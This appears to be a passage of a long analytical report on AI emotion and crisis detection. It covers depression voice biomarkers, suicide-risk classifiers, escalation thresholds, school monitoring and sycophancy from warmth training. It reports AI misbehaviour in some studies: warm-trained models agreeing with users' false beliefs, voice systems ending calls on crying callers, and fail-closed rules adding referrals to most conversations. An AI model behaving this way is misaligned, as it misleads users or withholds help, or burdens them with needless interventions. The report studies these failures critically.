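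The researchers then built their own system for E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ with 275 participants, and tested it on each person after training it only on the others. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.72. It identified 54 of the 86 depressed people and correctly classified 155 of the other 189 as not depressed, a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 82%. The system used transcripts, and adding audio did not consistently improve its performance.

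Ishikawa and Duke compared passages where participants discussed their symptoms with passages where the same people discussed other things. The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the symptom passages, while the audio model's estimate did not change. Text models seem to do well largely because interviews prompt people to describe their symptoms.

The largest study of voice alone, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), tested software from Kintsugi, a Californian start-up. The study recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each participant filled in the PHQ-9 and spent at least 25 seconds answering "How was your day?" The company trained its model on 10,442 people and evaluated it on another 4,456. Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5% against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more.

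These figures leave out 920 people, a fifth of the evaluation group, for whom the software returned no result. Its sensitivity was 59% for men and 74% for women, so it missed a larger share of depressed men. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it. More than 45% of participants scored above 10, a far higher share than in the general population, so a larger share of flags would be false in ordinary use.

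*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* is closer to real use, because it tested a model on recorded calls between patients and case managers. The study reports a sensitivity and specificity of about 73% against the PHQ-8. The model used both the sound of the speech and the words spoken, and it underestimated how severe the symptoms were in the most depressed patients.

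Kintsugi later released a depression model trained on calls from about 35,000 people, which let outsiders test it. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, applied it unchanged to the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC datasets and to recordings of 136 pregnant women. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

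The AUC was 0.71 on both interview collections. For the pregnant women, it was 0.51 when the PHQ-8 defined depression, which is no better than guessing. It was 0.65 on the same recordings when a modified Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale defined depression.

A likely explanation is that the PHQ-8 asks about sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy disturbs even in women who are not depressed. The Edinburgh scale concentrates on feelings, and the model's scores were most closely related to answers to the question about crying. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, the difference between the two AUCs could plausibly be as small as 0.02, and the women answered the Edinburgh questions on a non-standard scale.

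Wiley and colleagues also trained their own model on the recordings of pregnant women, using strict safeguards against leakage. Its AUC was 0.49 for the outcome they had registered in advance.

### Suicide risk on a crisis line

Crisis-line counsellors can't see callers and often speak to them only once, so a reliable warning from the voice would be valuable. In *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with 525 calls about suicide to a helpline in north-west China. Callers counted as low risk if they had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and as high risk if they had a plan and were preparing to act within 72 hours, or had recently attempted suicide. Clinical psychology raters used the recordings to check the counsellors' classifications.

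The researchers kept 164 calls with a clear risk level and extracted 273 clips in which the caller talked about suicide. Their best model classified 75% of the test clips correctly and identified 76% of the high-risk ones (its sensitivity). The published rates imply a specificity of about 74% and a test set of about 55 clips, 21 of them high-risk. With so few high-risk clips, the true sensitivity could be from about 55% to 90%.

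The task was also easier than a counsellor's because human raters had already found the moments when callers spoke about suicide, and the researchers had dropped the calls that were hard to classify. High-risk callers were younger and more often male than low-risk callers, and a model could partly infer age and sex from the voice.

Data leakage may also have inflated the 75% score. With 50 standard measures of pitch, loudness and voice quality, no model was right more than 49% of the time. The score rose to 75% when Su and colleagues replaced these with the 50 measures, out of 6,373, most closely related to the risk labels. They describe this selection before they describe dividing the calls into training and test sets. If they used the test calls in the selection, some of the improvement is artificial, because with so many measures some will match the labels by chance.

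Counsellors' risk ratings also predict callers' later behaviour imperfectly. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports on 1,656 young people whom a Chinese hotline had rated high risk and could follow up. Within 12 months, 278 (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act. Software that copied the ratings perfectly would therefore flag mostly people who did not go on to act, although the hotline's help may have kept some of them from acting.

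In *A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Chinese university students read 16 set sentences into their phones. The researchers compared 48 students who had screened negative with 48 whose suicidal thoughts a counsellor had confirmed in an interview. They kept each student's recordings together when dividing the data into training and test sets. The best model had an AUC of 0.81, but it missed 13 of the 48 students with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 48. The researchers have not yet tested it on people outside this group.

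One reason the study gives for using the voice is that people hide suicidal thoughts on questionnaires. But it excluded students whose answers suggested concealment, to avoid mislabelling them, so it can't show whether the voice reveals what people hide.

### Kintsugi's application to the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that claims to detect depression as a medical device. The company Kintsugi applied through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no approved equivalent. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of Kintsugi's slides on the FDA's website, lists four one-hour meetings with the agency, one a year from 2022 to 2025. The meetings covered the choice of ground truth, the trial design, the minimum accuracy and the evidence that the software would be useful in clinics.

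For the application, Kintsugi ran a prospective, double-blind study comparing its software with the SCID-5 interview, a much better standard than a questionnaire. The slides refer to a lower bound of 75% for sensitivity and specificity but do not give the study's results. They also refer to an "indeterminate" rate of 35%, so about a third of people would get no clear result.

Kintsugi also points out that the interview is an unreliable standard, and gives its kappa as 0.28. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on about 70% of patients, but that the second confirmed only half of the first one's diagnoses. Software could then look inaccurate just because it disagreed with one clinician where another would have agreed with it. The figure may come from field trials of the diagnostic criteria, whose low agreement Maran and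 colleagues also cite. A structured interview might be more reliable.

Kintsugi shut down after failing to secure FDA clearance in time for its depression-detecting AI, Hart (2026) reports in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, the company's founder, Grace Chang, announced that it was ending commercial operations and releasing its core technology after $30 million of investment. Her letter mentions navigating "the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could take to mean that the FDA had cleared the product.

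Kintsugi argued that software that gave no result for 35% of patients would still increase screening about 15-fold, because clinicians screen fewer than 4% of primary care patients. This compares software that runs on every call with questionnaires that clinicians rarely use, but a clinic that can analyse every call could also ask every patient two screening questions.

### Two questions compared with a voice recording

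The PHQ-2 takes less than a minute and consists of the first two questions of the PHQ-9, which ask about low mood and loss of interest or pleasure. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compares the PHQ-2 with the full PHQ-9, which Mazur and colleagues also used as the standard for voice screening. *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder* compares the PHQ-2 with a diagnostic interview of Dutch primary care patients. Wiley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of individual patients' data for the PHQ-9 itself.

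| Method | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kintsugi's voice software, excluding people with no verdict | PHQ-9 | 71% | 74% |
| PHQ-2, cutoff of 3 | PHQ-9 | 73% | 96% |
| PHQ-2, cutoff of 2 | PHQ-9 | 94% | 70% |
| PHQ-2, cutoff of 3 | Interview | 42% | 94% |
| PHQ-9, cutoff of 10 | Interview | 85% | 85% |

Measured against the PHQ-9, the two-question PHQ-2 finds about as many depressed people as the voice software and raises far fewer false alarms. With the lower cutoff, it finds many more and raises slightly more false alarms. This comparison favours the PHQ-2 because its two questions are also in the PHQ-9, so some agreement between them is guaranteed. The interview results are a fairer test, and in them the PHQ-2 missed more than half of the cases at its usual cutoff.

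The voice software would probably do worse against an interview too. Suppose that the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and that the voice carries no information about depression beyond what the PHQ-9 captures. Then

sensitivity against interview = (0.85 × 0.713) + (0.15 × 0.265) ≈ 65%

specificity against interview = (0.85 × 0.735) + (0.15 × 0.287) ≈ 67%

The first term in each line covers people the questionnaire classifies correctly, and the second covers people it misclassifies. The software would do better than this if it detected depression that the questionnaire misses.

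Questionnaires have problems too. *Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder in adult patients*, a study of 178 Spanish primary care patients, found a sensitivity of 95% but a specificity of only 67% at the usual cutoff. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* found that sensitivity ranged from 27% to 95% across studies in sub-Saharan Africa, though the studies used different cutoffs. Questionnaires also depend on people being willing to answer honestly.

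The best argument for voice screening is that it might find people who deny their symptoms. Most existing evidence can't support this, because the models were trained and tested against questionnaire scores. A depressed person who hides their symptoms on the form is labeled healthy, so if the software flags them, that counts as an error. To test the argument, researchers would have to record people who score low on a questionnaire, interview all of them, and check whether the software flags those found to be depressed.

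## When an inferred state should trigger escalation

A false alarm from a depression screener usually leads to an unnecessary questionnaire or appointment. When a voice assistant detects signs of a crisis, it has to either carry on, ask a question, bring in a member of staff or send someone to the caller's door, often while the caller is still on the line. Sending the police to someone who is fine does far more harm than asking them an unnecessary question, so the same signs can justify a question but not a police visit. The right response depends on the detector's error rates, how common crises are, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

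### One detector at two base rates

A hypothetical service handles 100,000 voice sessions, of which 500 (0.5%) involve a crisis. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 400 of the 500 crises and raises 9,950 false alarms in the other 99,500 sessions. About 4% of its 10,350 flags are correct.

If 20% of the sessions involved a crisis, as might happen on a crisis line, the same detector would find 16,000 crises and raise 8,000 false alarms. About 67% of its flags would be right.

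These figures are quicker to calculate using odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a crisis by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 8 for this detector. At a 0.5% base rate, a flag raises the odds from 1:199 to 8:199, a probability of about 4%. At a 20% base rate, it raises them from 1:4 to 8:4, or about 67%.

A base rate of 0.5% is plausible but may be high for a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations (1%) on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The detector in the example is also better than the voice systems in the June 2026 test, even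 when those systems had their most effective instructions.

### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the probability that a flagged person is in crisis. If the assistant acts and nothing is wrong, it causes the cost of a false alarm, F. If it does nothing and the person is in crisis, it causes the cost of a miss, M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

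p > F / (F + M)

If the response is a gentle question, a miss might be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/51, or about 2%. If the response is a police visit, a false alarm does much more harm, so a miss might be only 5 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 1/6, or about 17%. The 4% flag in the example therefore justifies a gentle question but not a police visit.

A detector can do more harm than having none. Each false alarm counts here as one unit of harm. With the gentle question, each missed case counts as 50 units, so never asking does 500 × 50 = 25,000 units of harm. Asking after every flag does 14,950, made up of 9,950 from false alarms and 5,000 from the 100 misses. With the police, each missed case counts as 5 units, so never sending them does 500 × 5 = 2,500 units of harm. Sending them after every flag does 10,450, about four times as much.

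The ratios of 50 and 5 are assumptions, but health economists have estimated similar thresholds for real treatments. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, describe a study of US primary care in which a safety plan and telephone calls were worth their cost if as few as 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, was 1.7%. They argue that critics are wrong to reject prediction tools just because most flags are false, since a low positive predictive value may be acceptable when the response is harmless and has other benefits. Fazel helped to develop one of these tools, but the argument is sound, and it implies that a harmful response needs a much higher positive predictive value.

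The rule requires a probability, but a classifier's raw score often isn't one. If a developer trains a detector on data in which half the examples are crises, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of crisis in that data. In a service where crises make up 0.5% of sessions, the same score means a probability of about 4%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel write that researchers studying suicide prediction have almost entirely overlooked whether predicted risks match observed ones.

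### Checking the same person every day

A false alarm rate that looks small for one check becomes large over many. If a detector has a 1% chance each day of wrongly flagging a person, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If a system has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm about a student each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over a 180-day school year is 84%. To keep the chance over a 30-day month down to 5%, the daily rate would have to be about 0.17%.

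This calculation treats each day's error as independent, but errors probably cluster by person. A detector that mistakes someone's flat voice for despair on Monday is likely to do so again on Tuesday. Fewer people then get false alarms, but those who do get them repeatedly. The total is still about 300 false alarms a month for 1,000 users.

Repeated checks also give a system more chances to detect a crisis that lasts. The service in the example could escalate only after flags in two consecutive sessions. If the errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to 1% and the sensitivity to 64%, and 24% of the double flags would be correct. That exceeds the 17% threshold, but a person in immediate danger may not have a second session.

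### Why three sensors are not three witnesses

Combining voice, face and pulse should work the same way as combining sessions. If three detectors each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent, all three would flag 51% of crises but only 0.1% of other sessions. At a 0.5% base rate, 72% of these triple flags would be correct.

But these detectors' errors have common causes. Running for a bus or laughing hard leaves a person breathless and red in the face, with a fast pulse. If something set off all three detectors in one ordinary session in 100, the share of triple flags that are correct would fall from 72% to about 19%. At five sessions in 100, it would be 5%, barely better than the 4% for one detector.

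The same problem limits systems that average several scores instead of counting flags. For n sensors whose errors have a correlation of r with each other,

noise in the average = noise in one sensor × √[(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n]

Averaging three equally noisy sensors with independent errors reduces the noise to 58% of that of a single sensor. If the correlation between each pair of sensors' errors is 0.5, averaging three sensors reduces the noise only to 82%, and no number of sensors can bring it below 71%.

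Training can add to the correlation. If a voice model and a face model both learned from observers' labels, both will repeat the observers' mistakes, and a person who hides fear from other people will hide it from both models. Models that read text can share mistakes too. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares three AI models from different companies that checked 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. They agreed on 93% of the items but tended to raise too many alarms compared with a psychologist. A majority vote among them would not remove an error they share.

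### Crisis detectors that read text

The best evidence on automated crisis detection comes from chatbots. People who type often state what is wrong, so chatbots have an easier task than software that analyzes tone of voice.

Verily, a health technology company, tested its crisis filter on 1,800 simulated messages and found a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2% (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025, *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*). The crisis messages were easy to tell from the rest, however, because about 91% of them stated the risk outright, while the non-crisis messages concerned matters such as appointments and insurance. On 794 messages from another company's collection, which focused on suicide and self-harm, sensitivity was still 98% but specificity fell to 86%.

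At a 0.5% base rate, these results imply that 38% of flags would be correct on messages like the first set and 3% on messages like the second. A 38% chance of being correct would clear the illustrative threshold for a police visit, while 3% would only just justify a gentle question. Nelson and colleagues, nearly all of whom hold shares in Verily, conclude that false alarms rule out fully automatic use and that people should check the alerts.

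Tests with equal numbers of crises and ordinary conversations overstate how often a system's interventions would be correct where crises are rare. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that 96% of its system's crisis interventions were correct, and presents this as protection against alert fatigue. The system caught 81% of high-risk samples and wrongly intervened in 3% of normal ones, which implies that about half of the test samples were high-risk. If crises made up 0.5% of conversations, about 12% of its interventions would be correct at the same detection and error rates.

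Stamatis and colleagues tested detection on 600 real conversations with Ash. A language model that checked the transcripts flagged all 6 conversations that clinicians had identified, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594. Its specificity was 99.2%, but only 6 of its 11 flags were right. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

A separate safety classifier, which runs during Ash's conversations, missed more. The checking model flagged 800 of 20,000 sessions as possible cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real, so the classifier missed at least 15% of the real cases in the flagged group. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the classifier did not recognise later references that used only the code.

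Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions that the classifier missed. Two layers that make different mistakes can therefore protect users much better than one. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The figures cover only whether users received a hotline number or similar information, not whether anyone used it.

Detecting a crisis also doesn't guarantee a useful response. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. The voice systems that recognised that a caller was crying and then ended the call failed in a similar way.

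### Alerts about schoolchildren

Thousands of US school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. In Lawrence, Kansas, one such product, Gaggle, sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework (Lurye 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). More than a third of the alerts were therefore useful, much better than the 4% in the example. Lurye's figures come from a public records request, because the companies don't publish false alarm rates. Nobody knows how many students in danger the software missed.

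Monitoring software can raise false alerts when students write about the subjects it looks for. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use* reports that some alerts came from college essays in which students described their struggles. One student said the software had flagged an edit to a friend's essay because it contained the words "mental health". In another district, in Vancouver, the software flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that many alerts there were serious and many others were false.

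The consequences depended on what each district did with an alert. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The figures don't show how many of those children needed to be in hospital. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in an online chat, and her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which in effect sets the threshold for police involvement close to zero.

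That case involved a threat, but the sequence would be the same for an inferred emotion. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the product was intended to find early warning signs before problems reached the police, and that the school had not used it that way. School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, so switching it off would also have a downside.

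### What a wrong or unwanted response does

People in a mental health crisis often find a police visit frightening. All four articles that covered the police in the review *Availability and consumer experience of mental health crisis services in Australia* described overwhelmingly negative experiences. People said officers often made the situation worse, and many described officers restraining them by force. Their experiences with teams of mental health clinicians were mixed but mostly positive. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* notes from earlier research that police involvement in the United States can also end in arrests, injuries and shootings.

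The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on who responds, and an assistant can't always choose who that is. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that only 28 US states had mobile crisis teams working around the clock, though 44 of the 50 largest cities had some programme that sends people other than police to certain emergency calls.

Crisis lines rarely send emergency services without the caller's consent, even though their callers are much more likely to be in danger than users of a general assistant. The 988 Lifeline (2024), the US suicide and crisis line, expects counsellors to call emergency services only when harm is imminent or under way and they can't agree on a less invasive plan with the caller. Of nearly two million calls from 2019 to 2023, about 1% ended in an involuntary rescue, according to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* Even among callers whom counsellors judged to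 be at imminent risk, about a quarter received one. By comparison, the detector in the example flags 10% of sessions.

False alarms also affect people who are never wrongly flagged. In a survey that CBS News cites, about one in five adults worried that using the crisis line could bring the police or a forced hospital stay. If users expect an assistant to report them, some will stop confiding in it, and the detector will miss them.

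The threshold formula assumes that acting helps a person who really is in crisis. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) tested this assumption for involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The assignment of patients to emergency doctors was close to random, and some doctors hospitalised more people than others, so the researchers could compare similar patients whom one doctor would hospitalise and another would release.

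For these judgment calls, hospitalisation raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It raised the probability of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Patients also lost earnings, and more of them went to homeless shelters. If acting makes things worse even for people in danger, M is negative, and no probability of danger is high enough to justify acting.

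These are preliminary results from one county, and they don't apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise. An assistant's flag would also lead to hospital only if the police or a family member agreed, and then a doctor did too. But the people an uncertain detector flags seem more likely to be judgment calls than clear cases.

Failing to escalate can be fatal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died. Failing to escalate can also lead to lawsuits. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has sued OpenAI for not notifying the authorities about the shooter's chats.

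A company that faces lawsuits over misses but rarely over false alarms has a reason to set a lower threshold for escalation than its users would want. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026). The company gave no baseline for comparison, and the count doesn't show how many referrals were right.

### Asking first

Asking a question takes little effort, and the answer is further evidence. Suppose the assistant in the example asks everyone it flags whether they are safe, and 70% of those in crisis and 2% of the others give a worrying answer. Those answers would come from 280 people in crisis and 199 others, so about 58% of the people who gave one would be in crisis. A worrying answer would multiply the odds of a crisis by 35, compared with 8 for the detector's flag.

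Asking fails when a person can't speak freely, for example because an abuser is in the room. The crying caller in the June test also said nothing was wrong. An assistant could offer to call back later, or ask something the caller can safely answer with a yes or no while someone else is listening. Asking also becomes less useful with repetition. An assistant using a detector with a 10% false alarm rate would ask a healthy daily user about three times a month whether they were all right, and that user might start to dismiss the question.

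### Graded steps and abstaining

An assistant can match its response to the probability that the inferred state is real, starting with the least harmful step. The table uses illustrative costs and assumes 80% detector sensitivity and a 0.5% base rate.

| Response | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability needed to act | Specificity needed to act on one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a gentle question | 50 times | 2% | 80% |
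| Offer to connect a member of staff | 20 times | 5% | 92% |
| Send the police | 5 times | 17% | 98% |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults nominate a friend or relative in advance. If OpenAI's software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour. If they agree, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, but not the chat itself. Because the user chose the contact, a false alarm should do much less harm than a police visit. But the announcement includes no figures on how many alerts are wrong, and the feature can't help people who have nobody to nominate.

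Sometimes the system should report that it can't tell what state the user is in, and it could then ask them. Designers can instead make a system "fail closed", meaning that it treats missing information as a sign of danger. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), fail-closed rules for mental health chatbots sent 364 of 500 conversations (73%) for rewriting with a referral. In 359 of those, the reason was that the system could not determine how distressed or impaired the user was and treated the missing information as a sign of danger. Users who see a referral in most conversations will probably learn to ignore it.

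### Human review and alarm fatigue

Human reviewers act as a second test. In the example, if they confirmed 90% of the flagged real crises and 5% of the false alarms, they would pass on 360 real cases and about 500 false ones. Then 42% of escalations would be right, compared with 4% without review, but the service would miss 140 crises instead of 100.

Reviewing 10,350 flags at ten minutes each would take 1,725 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and only one flag in 26 would be real. People who see mostly false alarms may stop paying attention, which is known as alarm fatigue. If it reduced the share of flagged crises that reviewers confirmed from 90% to 60%, the service would miss 260 of the 500 crises. Nelson and colleagues warn about alarm fatigue, as do Seyedsalehi and Fazel, but neither paper measures it. The nearest evidence in these cases is from Lawrence, where a district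 leader apologised to staff for the large number of alerts from the new software.

The choice of model can greatly change reviewers' workload. The three models in *aipsy-judge* flagged 10.7%, 12.0% and 16.2% of the same items, so switching from the model that flagged the fewest to the one that flagged the most would give reviewers about 50% more work.

People are also imperfect judges of danger. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance. The clinicians who reviewed Ash's sessions agreed with each other 97% of the time, but they only had to decide whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which is much easier than judging whether someone will act.

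*Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026) compared people with models on a different task, predicting which online discussions would turn hostile. People raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the best model but also caught fewer of the real cases. They seemed to hold back when they expected the tension to pass, and with practice they became more accurate and raised fewer false alarms. If crisis reviewers behave similarly, adding them will reduce unwanted interventions but cause some extra misses. The reduction justifies those misses when the intervention is a police visit, but not when it is a gentle question, which an assistant can ask without waiting for a reviewer.

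## Adjusting care and persuasion to an inferred mood

An assistant can also act on a guess about someone's feelings without alerting anybody. It might speak more gently, suggest a breathing exercise, or hold a sales offer until the user sounds cheerful. The user may never learn about the guess and so have no chance to correct it.

### Whether sensing adds anything to asking

The best evidence on care comes from *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which compared two versions of a stress-support chatbot over four weeks. The study recruited 60 adults from a university community, 30 for each version. Every two days, participants wrote about a recent stressful situation and then chatted about it. Both versions kept a summary of earlier chats and suggested exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches practical coping skills. One version also received smart-ring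 data, such as sleep, heart rate and activity, and compared the previous day's data with the wearer's average.

Participants rated their stress on a standard ten-question scale from 0 to 40. The average fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the group with rings and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The researchers estimated that stress fell about 2.3 points more with the ring data, but the margin of error ran from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less, so there may have been no real difference. The ring group also started with higher stress, and people with high scores tend to drift back towards their usual level anyway. During the chats, mood improved by about the same amount in both groups.

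The study was too small to detect anything but a fairly large effect. The researchers also did not assign participants to groups at random. Participants answered one of two flyers, one of which advertised the ring, so the groups may have differed from the start. Only one group wore rings, so the study can't separate the effect of the information the chatbot had from the effect of wearing a new gadget.

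The ring data made the chatbot feel more personal. Among those who had it, 44% praised the chatbot's tailored responses, compared with 14% of the others, but the two groups rated its recommendations about equally. Of the ring wearers, 48% reported sensor or tracking problems. One had slept well and received a high sleep score from the ring, but the chatbot said the sleep was bad. Ring wearers also wrote less about their stress, and the researchers suggest that the data may have replaced some of the wearers' own reflection.

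Sensing might still help systems choose the right moment to offer support. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study in which sensor-triggered prompts led people to complete more stress exercises than scheduled prompts did, but did not reduce stress significantly more.

The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* describes a more ambitious system, UbiMyTherapist, as a digital therapy assistant that runs on smartwatches, phones and earbuds and continuously monitors the user's emotional state. Its lead developer says there that real-time emotional context "makes a real difference", but the user study behind the claim used simulated emotional records instead of real-time data. In *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, Al Ghoul (2026) explains that 24 volunteers typed messages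 while playing a fictional person, such as a student before exams or someone grieving for a friend. Al Ghoul wrote the emotional records to match each story. The volunteers tried four versions of the assistant, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Version | Empathy | Personalisation | Would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.63 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| With instructions to act as a therapist | 3.38 | 3.38 | 2.83 |
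| With passages from a therapy textbook as well | 4.04 | 4.00 | 3.46 |
| With the user's history and emotional records as well | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.30 |

Simple instructions produced most of the improvement. The last step added personal history and emotional records together, so the separate effect of the emotional records is unknown. Those records were also correct by design, whereas a real watch would often be wrong. The order of testing may have raised the full version's ratings, because 16 of the 24 volunteers used it last, straight after plain GPT-4o, which scored lowest. The volunteers rated how the conversations seemed to them while playing a character, so the study didn't measure whether anyone felt better.

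*Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) reports interviews with mental health experts about a chatbot that starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress. The study did not measure outcomes. So far, sensing seems to make support feel more personal, but there is no good evidence that it improves people's wellbeing more than asking them how they are.

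### What warmth costs in accuracy

Being warmer, the obvious way to adapt to a sad user, can make a model less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

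The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The increases of 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract are well above the average in the main analysis.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a false belief. When users suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

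The Oxford Internet Institute's accompanying page, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a medical example. Most models call it a hoax when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response."

Warmth seems to be the cause, rather than retraining in general. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

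These models were warm all the time, whereas a mood-sensitive assistant would become warm when it inferred that a user was sad. In the closest test, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three ordinary models to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than in the always-warm models, though one model lost up to 14 points when users also stated a false belief.

If the training results did carry over, wrong guesses would cause most of the damage. Suppose that an assistant answers 10,000 questions, 1,000 of them from sad users, and detects sadness with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%. It would switch to a warm style for 700 sad users and 2,700 others. The extra errors would be

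(700 × 0.119) + (2,700 × 0.074) ≈ 83 + 200 = 283

About 70% of the extra wrong answers would go to people who were not sad and did not need a warmer tone. This is a rough upper estimate, since prompting a model to be warmer seems to reduce its accuracy less than training it to be warmer, and all five models are now old.

### The case for adapting to feelings

An assistant should still respond to how people feel. A customer panicking about a stolen card needs shorter sentences and a slower pace than one checking a balance, and a bank clerk would make the same adjustment. If the assistant wrongly infers panic, a calm customer hears the same facts explained slightly slowly. This error does little harm because only the delivery changes, whereas in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments the content changed as well.

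Chatbots may also be good at comforting people. Vivek (2026), in *AI is becoming the shoulder we cry on, and that worries me*, reports a study in which leading chatbots did better than people at easing anger and fear. But calming anger is a different skill from detecting it, and a chatbot doesn't need to detect anger when a user types "I'm furious."

The best argument for sensing is that people sometimes overlook their own state. One participant in the ring study said the ring had helped them realise they could be stressed without noticing. Another participant's experience shows why the chatbot should treat its data as a reason to ask. The chatbot had linked their higher activity and lower recovery to stress, but they explained that they had used the energy travelling with a partner. Shimgekar and colleagues recommend presenting such data as a question that the user can answer. Their chatbot's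 instructions already gave priority to the participant's account when it conflicted with the ring's data.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty is an open question.

### Persuasion without reading anyone's mood

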